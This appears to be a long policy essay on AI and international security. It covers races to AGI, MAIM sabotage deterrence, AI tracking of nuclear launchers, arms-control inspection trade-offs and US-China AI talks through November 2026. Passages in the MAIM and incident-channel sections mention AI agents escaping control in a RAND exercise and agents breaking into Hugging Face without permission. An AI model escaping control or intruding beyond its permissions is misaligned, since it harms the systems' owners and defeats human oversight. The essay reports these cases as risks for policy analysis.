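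Most military AI probably belongs at the less decisive end. An army does not win a war just because its drones recognise tanks slightly better than its rival's, so these models suggest that both sides would usually be safer if each knew what the other had. A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, would be much more decisive if a lead of a few months brought lasting dominance, though nobody has measured m for either race.

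The belief that an AI race is decisive may be enough to make states rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive, even if the state itself disagrees. Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world could encourage that belief. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than AGI), and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into one.

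Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are more likely to miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could improve stability. In the Emery-Xu model, by contrast, clarity about how to build the technology makes a race more dangerous, because each state then knows that extra effort will produce results. Faster development might reduce the misjudgments between states that concern Kreps but worsen the problem in the model, where states knowingly accept the risk of an accident.

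### What earlier technology races show

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with four historical cases. The United States raced to build missiles when it wrongly believed it was far behind. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons but know they are far behind, such as Argentina and Brazil, have stayed out of the race under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, President Eisenhower sped up a programme he had given low priority, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same.

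These cases are real, but they were chosen to illustrate the model and do not test it. They mostly show how hard states competed rather than how many precautions they dropped. South Africa is also an awkward example of a close race, because its six weapons left it far behind the superpowers.

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is better evidence about safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test.

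This sequence fits the prediction that states take more risks as success becomes more certain. Uncertainty about Germany's progress helped to start the project, but it cannot explain the decision to go ahead with the test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. A programme started out of fear can keep taking risks after the threat has gone.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

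A state that rushes to win the race endangers itself as well as its rivals. A state that fears losing could instead launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that even a large shift in power need not cause a preventive attack if rivals can see the preparations. A state will not start a new weapons programme if it knows its rival would notice and attack. If the programme might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret. Its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme.

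An invented example shows how innocent states become targets. State A can give up 1 point to start a secret weapons programme that earns it 4 points if it succeeds. State B loses 10 points if the programme succeeds. B can prevent this by attacking, but it loses 3 points if it does. The attack hurts A equally whether or not A has a programme.

If B can see what A is doing, it attacks only if A starts a programme, so A does not start one and there is peace. If B can see nothing, A will build if B never attacks, but if B always attacks, A has no reason to build and the attacks are pointless. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, with A building 30 per cent of the time and B attacking 75 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of those attacks, A has no programme.

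This gets worse when B loses less by attacking. If B loses only 1, A builds just 10 per cent of the time, but B attacks as often as before, and 90 per cent of its attacks hit a state with no programme. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. The percentages in the example are extreme, because real governments have some evidence of whether a rival is arming.

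Their historical example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The American government claimed that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but its inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The example is observed behaviour, but it is one case, and people still dispute how much the suspicion mattered compared with other motives.

Suspicion does not always lead to war. The United States suspected South Africa of seeking a nuclear bomb because it refused international inspections of its reactors. In response, the United States stopped selling it nuclear fuel but did not attack. South Africa's bomb did not threaten American power, so the argument gave no reason to expect an attack. The argument applies much better to fear of a rival's superintelligence, which some people expect to bring lasting dominance.

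### Deterrence by sabotage

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for the great powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They argue that a state making an aggressive bid for superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missile strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

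IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the proposal's claim that this kind of deterrence will arise by default from its claim that governments should try to strengthen it. The first claim assumes that China would sabotage American projects to avoid losing its power, and that the United States would back down to avoid a third world war. Both are guesses about how leaders would behave in a situation none of them has faced.

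MAIM could work as Debs and Monteiro describe, with the threat of attack keeping the peace, if a rival's project is easy to see. When it is hard to see, officials have to decide how much suspicion justifies sabotage. In the invented example, attacking makes sense when the chance that a programme is dangerous is greater than the attacker's losses from attacking divided by the loss the attack would prevent. If a cyberattack's losses are one-hundredth of the feared loss, a suspicion of just over 1 per cent is enough, assuming the attack works. Bombing a nuclear-armed country could bring losses almost as great as losing the race, so it would require near certainty. Covert sabotage that carries small losses for the attacker is therefore more likely than bombing to hit harmless projects.

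AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that neither the United States nor China could reliably tell when the other had crossed the line. Chips and data centres are imperfect guides to capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was developed with much less infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The article also warns that research spread over many laboratories is hard to follow, and that a breakthrough could happen too quickly for a rival to confirm it.

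In its example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. American officials conclude that China is surging ahead, order sabotage and provoke retaliation. In the opposite mistake, American spies miss a new way of designing models and China reaches superintelligence first. A government that fears the second mistake more will accept more false alarms, as the cautious intelligence services did in the earlier two-state game.

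It is also unclear how close to superintelligence a rival would have to be to provoke an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state gets imperfect information about another country's weapons programme. Whether the strong state attacks depends more on how close it thinks the programme is to completion than on whether the programme exists. Scientists know roughly what a nuclear bomb requires, so a nuclear programme has a recognisable end, but nobody knows what the last step to superintelligence would look like. Two intelligence services could therefore see the same data centre and disagree by years about how much time remained.

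MAIM could make evidence about AI progress less reliable. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to make Americans fear it, but a state that expects sabotage has a reason to understate its progress. According to AI Frontiers, states would become more secretive and might spread disinformation to make their projects look less advanced than they are. A rival that knows this will not believe an honest report of slow progress. Spying could cause trouble too, because an agent who monitors a project can also steal its methods, and the target cannot be sure which the agent is doing.

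Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise part of the problem. They want states to learn to tell destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and suggest that AI might eventually help with verification. But the verification tools would have to exist before the projects they are meant to check, and governments would have to trust the tools.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may fail, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that appears harmless. They think the danger would be greater if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They also cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet weapons. But Kennedy had photographs of those missile sites, so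 the crisis is weak evidence that leaders would take the same risk over something they only suspected.

*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game in which teams representing countries and companies compete to develop AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' reflections on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Losing blocs often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI, and espionage and deception were common. Players do not suffer the consequences of a war they start, so the games are better evidence that losing creates a temptation to attack than that a government would act on it.

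After covert sabotage, the victim would also have to work out who was responsible. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. They found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. The scenario was not about MAIM, but a country whose AI project suddenly failed would have a similar problem and could retaliate for an accident.

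Other proposals depend less on observing the rival accurately. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make the companies, computers and other resources behind its AI more resilient. If sabotage would cause only a brief delay, a rival has less reason to attempt it on suspicion alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds in a game-theory model that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, could create conditions for cooperation. Both governments would have to believe in the shared danger, however, and they may be as uncertain about it as about each other's progress.

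### Whether AI can find hidden nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states hide some of their missiles in submarines or on mobile trucks so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. AI might make these submarines and trucks easier to find by sorting through data from drones, satellites and undersea sensors faster than people can.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out the case for and against AI making mobile launchers and submarines vulnerable to attack. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. But an attacker would have to find the weapons, relay their positions and strike before they moved. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental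 missile. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and tracking submarines continuously would take a huge number of sensors.

The attacker would also need to find almost everything at once. Suppose AI has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. On average five launchers would survive, and the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of finding them all would be 37 per cent. James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could defeat such a strike even if a superintelligence planned it.

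A state with launchers to protect cannot test its rival's software for finding them, so it has to plan on an estimate. If it wants 20 launchers to survive and thinks the rival can find half, it needs 40. If it thinks the rival can find nine in ten, it needs 200. If it builds 200 and the rival can find only half, 100 would survive. The rival would see an arsenal five times as large as retaliation seems to require, and might conclude that the weapons are meant for a first strike.

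A worried state could instead spread its launchers over a wider area or keep more submarines at sea. This would add fewer weapons for a rival to count, but would make it harder for leaders to stay in contact with their forces during a crisis. China's construction of many new missile silos is consistent with fear of losing its ability to retaliate. It is poor evidence that AI causes such fear, because American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons could have caused it too.

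Horowitz is more concerned with how a frightened state might itself use AI. He argues that the more confident a government is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to accept dangerous uses of AI in its nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war has more reason to let software detect an attack, or even launch missiles automatically. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation more tempting than countries with more secure forces would.

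Some observed behaviour supports his view. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch authority if the military leadership stopped responding after an attack. More recently, Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle intended to carry a nuclear weapon. In 2016 the American general responsible for bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly because of its nuclear role.

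Other explanations fit these examples too. Horowitz points out that Russia's conventional forces are weaker than America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, and that authoritarian leaders may prefer machines to soldiers they do not trust. Accounts of Perimeter differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Public promises do not settle the question, because China, France, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of the key decisions about nuclear weapons, although their forces are not equally secure. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to assess the question empirically.

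His argument depends on what governments believe about AI as much as on what it can do. He expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust a new technology more than its performance justifies. An attacker might then take risks in a crisis because it overrates its own tracking software, while its rival, which also overrates that software, prepares to launch its missiles before it loses them. This could happen even if neither side had a working system. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

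One weakness of early-warning software based on machine learning is that engineers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks, because there are too few real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use machine learning, wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed on the warning. But better software could also help, by detecting real launches sooner and giving leaders more time to check false alarms.

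Building a larger arsenal may sometimes be less dangerous than using AI in risky ways. Horowitz notes that more weapons or better launchers could reduce a state's need for such uses. A country that fears being tracked will alarm its rivals if it builds more missiles, but they will have years to respond. They may have only minutes if it instead lets software decide whether an attack has begun.

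## Why governments conceal, and what disclosure can achieve

A state that builds 200 missile launchers because it overestimates a rival's tracking software could save a lot of money if the rival showed it the software. The rival has reason to refuse, because software is easier to defeat once an enemy has examined it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of reluctance explains much of the world's arms spending, which they put at $2.7 trillion for 2016.

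Fear that rivals will cheat in secret is the more familiar explanation for why states don't limit their weapons, but Coe and Vaynman think it is incomplete, since a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. With enough inspection, the other side would not need to trust it, or even know whether it was hostile. But inspectors see more than they came to check. Someone looking for banned missiles at a base, for example, also learns how the base is defended.

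### The transparency–security trade-off

An arms control agreement needs enough inspection to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use its findings to attack. These requirements can conflict, as an invented example shows.

State B would gain 6 points by cheating undetected and lose 4 if inspectors caught it. It stops benefiting from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent, where the expected loss (0.6 × 4) equals the expected gain (0.4 × 6). State A, which sends the inspectors, gets 10 points from keeping the agreement. Attacking B would be worth only 4 points to A if it knew nothing about B's bases. But inspections reveal targets, and every 10 percentage points of detection add 0.8 points to the value of an attack, so A prefers the agreement only while the chance of detection is below 75 per cent. Both states therefore prefer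 to keep the agreement when the chance of detection is between 60 and 75 per cent.

Suppose the inspections revealed more about B's bases, so that every 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of detecting cheating added 1.2 points to the value of an attack. A would then prefer to attack if the chance of detection were above 50 per cent, while B would still cheat if it were below 60 per cent. No level of inspection would prevent both cheating and an attack, although both states would be better off with the agreement.

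In Coe and Vaynman's full model, A's "attack" can also stand for sanctions, sabotage or its own build-up. They find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The minimum level of inspection rises when B could arm quickly, when the new weapon would greatly shift the balance of power, or when the weapon resembles civilian equipment. The maximum level falls when B keeps other secrets in the same buildings. A country with a free press and privately owned factories can admit inspectors more safely than one whose army also protects the regime from its own people.

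In the model, inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Inspectors of dual-use software could easily make false accusations, so an agreement on military AI might be harder to reach than the model implies.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each country could check without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that its own sources would tell it about one. Aircraft were much harder to monitor because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers.

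Inspections could have covered armies and air forces. British and French officials thought the victors had successfully supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. But Britain did not want inspectors on its own territory. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. American officials likewise feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

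The United States and the Soviet Union overcame the problem in the 1980s, while negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles that moved on trucks and could be hidden from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed close inspection of only one production site, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

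No such compromise emerged with Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had concealed the weapons and also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Saddam had good reason to fear that inspections would help somebody kill him.

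Coe and Vaynman argue that intrusive enough inspections would have satisfied Washington, because American investigators established the truth after the 2003 invasion. But those investigators were working in an occupied country, so their success does not show that any government in power could have accepted the same access. The rivalries in the study account for about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. The trade-off hindered some negotiations in each rivalry, but that does not show that it caused all of this spending.

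### Secrets worth showing

Governments also reveal some secrets without a treaty. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, but a rival that knows about it may find a defence. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the rival could counter it. For example, a navy with two independent ways of tracking submarines could reveal one and still rely on the other. But if its only method depends on a fault in the enemy's propellers, it should conceal that method because the enemy could fix the fault.

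Revealing a weapon can also teach other countries how to build it. Allison and Herzog (2020) raised this risk in *Correspondence*, in a reply to Green and Long.

Applied to military AI, the argument suggests that states will show their drones but hide the details of the software. A parade would not reveal how to fool a drone's target recognition, but a realistic demonstration could show a rival which disguises defeat it. Rivals therefore see impressive displays and few failures, which makes them more likely to overestimate what the systems can do.

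Some states may disclose a capability to provoke a rival into spending money on defences against something it only partly understands. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, lists this among the uses of disclosure. Some Chinese military experts suspected that the American "Hellscape" plans were meant to have this effect.

### What an AI inspector would learn

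Unlike a tank, a trained AI model is a file, so an inspector with access to it could leave with a copy of the weapon. Even test results would be useful to an enemy. A rival that had seen the results of DARPA's experiment with the Marines would have known that a cardboard box could defeat the system.

The minimum level of inspection would also be high, because an army could remove a banned feature before the inspectors arrived and restore it after they left, and a civilian program for recognising vehicles may differ little from a military one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread widely through both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and in doing so they will see a great deal besides the weapon. AI meets both conditions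 more fully than almost any earlier military technology.

Some information about AI would be much safer to share. A government could explain how it tests autonomous weapons, who must approve their use and what happens when a drone loses contact with its operator, without handing over a model or its test scores. Rivals could then find the weapons' behaviour in a crisis less surprising, though they would not learn how good the weapons were.

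### Reporting military spending

Since the early 1980s, the United Nations has asked its members to report their military spending every year. The standard form is a large table that breaks spending down by purpose, such as personnel, operations, procurement and research, and by army, navy, air force and other parts of the military. Governments can choose a simpler form or submit only a total, and those without armed forces can report zero.

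Reporting is voluntary and nobody audits the figures. In the peak years of the early 2000s, about 80 countries took part, well under half of the membership, and participation has usually been lower since. China has filed some reports, and outsiders rely on them to see how its spending is divided between personnel, training and equipment.

The UN form has no line for AI. Its procurement categories include aircraft, ships and electronics, so an autonomous drone would probably count as an aircraft and its command software as electronics or research. Even a complete and honest American report would therefore not reveal most military AI spending. The UN could add a line for AI, but governments would first have to agree on what belongs in it, which even the Pentagon's budget documents leave unclear.

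Argentina and Chile tried a more demanding approach. They had nearly gone to war in 1978 over islands at the southern tip of South America, but had settled almost all their border disputes by the late 1990s. They then asked the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean to design a common method for measuring their defence spending, which it published in 2001. Each country kept different military spending outside its defence ministry's budget. Chile, for example, set aside a tenth of its state copper company's export sales for buying weapons. A common method stops each side from choosing the definition that makes the other look more heavily armed.

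Using an outside body also eased the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could have wide access if it passed on only what the agreement required, although both sides would have to trust it. Argentina and Chile both accepted economists from a UN commission, and the two governments were disclosing their spending rather than the location of their missiles.

The method is weak evidence that openness about spending prevents arms races, because relations between the two countries had already improved when the work began. They may have been able to compare budgets because they no longer expected to fight. A similar exercise by the United States and China could settle whether to count veterans' care and how to compare prices, two choices behind much of the dispute over China's total military spending. It would not reveal programmes that either government left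 out of its accounts.

### Confidence-building measures for AI

A confidence-building measure is a notification, exchange of information or contact meant to reduce fear of attack without limiting weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a range of such measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. Governments have adopted few of them, and mostly as general promises.

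| Proposal | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Britain, France and the United States promised this in 2022, and China and the United States affirmed it together in 2024 |
| Keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles | No agreement, and Russia has worked on the nuclear-armed Poseidon |
| Agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, like the American and Soviet navies' 1972 agreement on incidents at sea | No agreement specific to autonomous systems |
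| Mark autonomous vehicles so that others can recognise them | No agreement among the major powers |
| Keep autonomous systems out of certain areas | No agreement among the major powers |
| Hold official and unofficial talks | Both have taken place between the United States and China |

The proposed rules on encounters would be especially useful for drones. If a Chinese drone approaches an American ship, the crew may not know whether a person is flying it, whether it will respond to a warning, or whether it can fire by itself. With a marking and an agreed signal, the crew could learn some of this without either side revealing any code. A state could break the rules in a war, or mark a drone falsely to gain surprise, but most encounters happen in peacetime, when both sides usually want to avoid an accident.

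Many countries have joined the broader agreements, but not always the most important ones. More than 50 have endorsed a declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023, but China and Russia have not. Representatives of governments, companies and universities have also met at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China supported the first summit's call to action in 2023, then declined to endorse the more detailed document of 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not.

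In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A later resolution arranged informal exchanges among governments in Geneva in 2026. Neither resolution requires governments to disclose what they are building. So far the resolutions have mainly gotten governments to state their views, which shows where they disagree but does little to correct estimates of anyone's forces.

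### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI in Switzerland in 2024, with poor results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

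In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credits years of unofficial talks among experts for the agreement, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). The statement is narrow, because it does not keep AI out of the systems that detect a missile attack or recommend a response. A leader with five minutes to judge a machine's warning would still be formally in control. Neither side can use the statement to check the other, which probably made it easier to agree on.

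Interest in talks revived in 2026, after alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. In September the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the delegations. Both men also lead the trade negotiations, and neither runs a military programme.

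After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further round of talks. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that they did not say when the channel would open, what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

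Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA expected the planned US-China incident channel to deal mainly with accidents. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without permission. Agents built on OpenAI's models had done this to the American AI platform Hugging Face in July. Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report such incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

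A working channel could stop one kind of false alarm. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power station, Washington could say so before Beijing concluded that the US military was responsible. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and a government planning a real cyberattack could use the channel to claim that the attack was an accident. The channel also would not reveal how many drones either side had or what they could do.

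Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", which could include a drone choosing a tank to attack, but also as covering only "major" military operations, which would allow that drone to fire without human involvement.

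VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, but that passage does not mention the military. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement may still matter as a sign of what both leaders are willing to say, but an intelligence officer could not use it to revise an estimate of Chinese or American drones.

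It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. The Shenzhen meeting apparently did not replace it, because five days later the Chinese news organisation Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month.

The US and Chinese militaries have their own contacts. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement from the Washington meeting (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). These talks could eventually cover autonomous drones, which the same ships and aircraft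 will encounter.

Such contacts are least reliable when relations are worst. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two countries agreed to restore it only in November 2023. If an AI incident occurred during a similar dispute, a call might go unanswered.

### What chips and data centres could prove

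Inspectors could learn much more from the computers that train AI than from a promise about how armies will use it. Only a few manufacturers make advanced chips, so an agreement could require each country to register them by serial number and let inspectors confirm where they are. Power use would show roughly how much computing a data centre was doing.

Registration alone would not show how the chips had been used. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the record.

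Sampling works well against large projects. If a secret project has used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the project used. If the project has used only 0.1 per cent, their chance falls to 26 per cent, and they would need to examine about 3,000 chips to raise it back to 95 per cent. These figures assume that every chip keeps its snapshots and that inspectors recognise a suspicious snapshot.

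The method is therefore much better suited to catching a bid for superintelligence, which would probably need a vast number of chips for months, than to counting military programmes. A team could adapt a finished model to recognise warships using a handful of chips for a few days. Inspectors would also miss unregistered chips, and more efficient training could make an agreed limit on computing too high. After training, inspectors could compare short digital fingerprints to confirm that a drone carried the same file they had examined earlier, but the army could replace the file the next day.

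These checks would have to protect commercial and military secrets, since a snapshot contains part of what makes a model valuable. Engineers could design equipment that reports only whether a training run exceeded an agreed size, much as the INF sensor distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones. Each government would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment or hidden a way to copy data from it.

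China would have another reason to refuse. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and an inventory of Chinese data centres would show American officials which restrictions Chinese companies had got round. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips abroad. China could reasonably expect any inventory to help the United States write its next rules. A neutral inspector that reported only violations of the agreement might reduce this risk, if the two governments could find one they both trusted.

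### When disclosure backfires

A government that has lied before will struggle to be believed when it tells the truth. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, and inspectors learned its extent only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Iraq later said, truthfully, that it had no such weapons, but American intelligence agencies assumed it had become better at hiding them. Tirpitz had the same difficulty in 1909. A first disclosure about military AI will be more convincing if the other side can check at least part of it independently, for example by comparing a declared number of drones with satellite images of the factory.

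A true disclosure can also alarm a state's partners. In the early 1930s, British officials worried that inspections would show France how little Britain could do to honour its promise, made in the Locarno treaty of 1925, to defend France against Germany. An American admission that US drones performed badly might reassure China but frighten Taiwan. If Taiwan then bought more missiles, China might be no safer than before.

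Revealing a weakness may tempt a rival to exploit it. Suppose Chinese commanders believe American drones could sink half of an invasion fleet, but American records show they could sink only about a tenth. Publishing the records would remove one reason for China to build more drones, but it would also remove one reason not to invade. The United States would be right to keep the records secret if China wanted to attack, but otherwise secrecy might prolong an unnecessary arms race.

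Disclosure can also confirm a rival's fears. If a government disclosed plans to seize a neighbour's territory, the neighbour would arm faster and would be right to do so. Even plans that both sides consider defensive can have this effect. Washington's public demands for unrestricted military use of AI had already drawn the *Terminator* warning from Beijing, and a fuller explanation of those demands might have caused more alarm.
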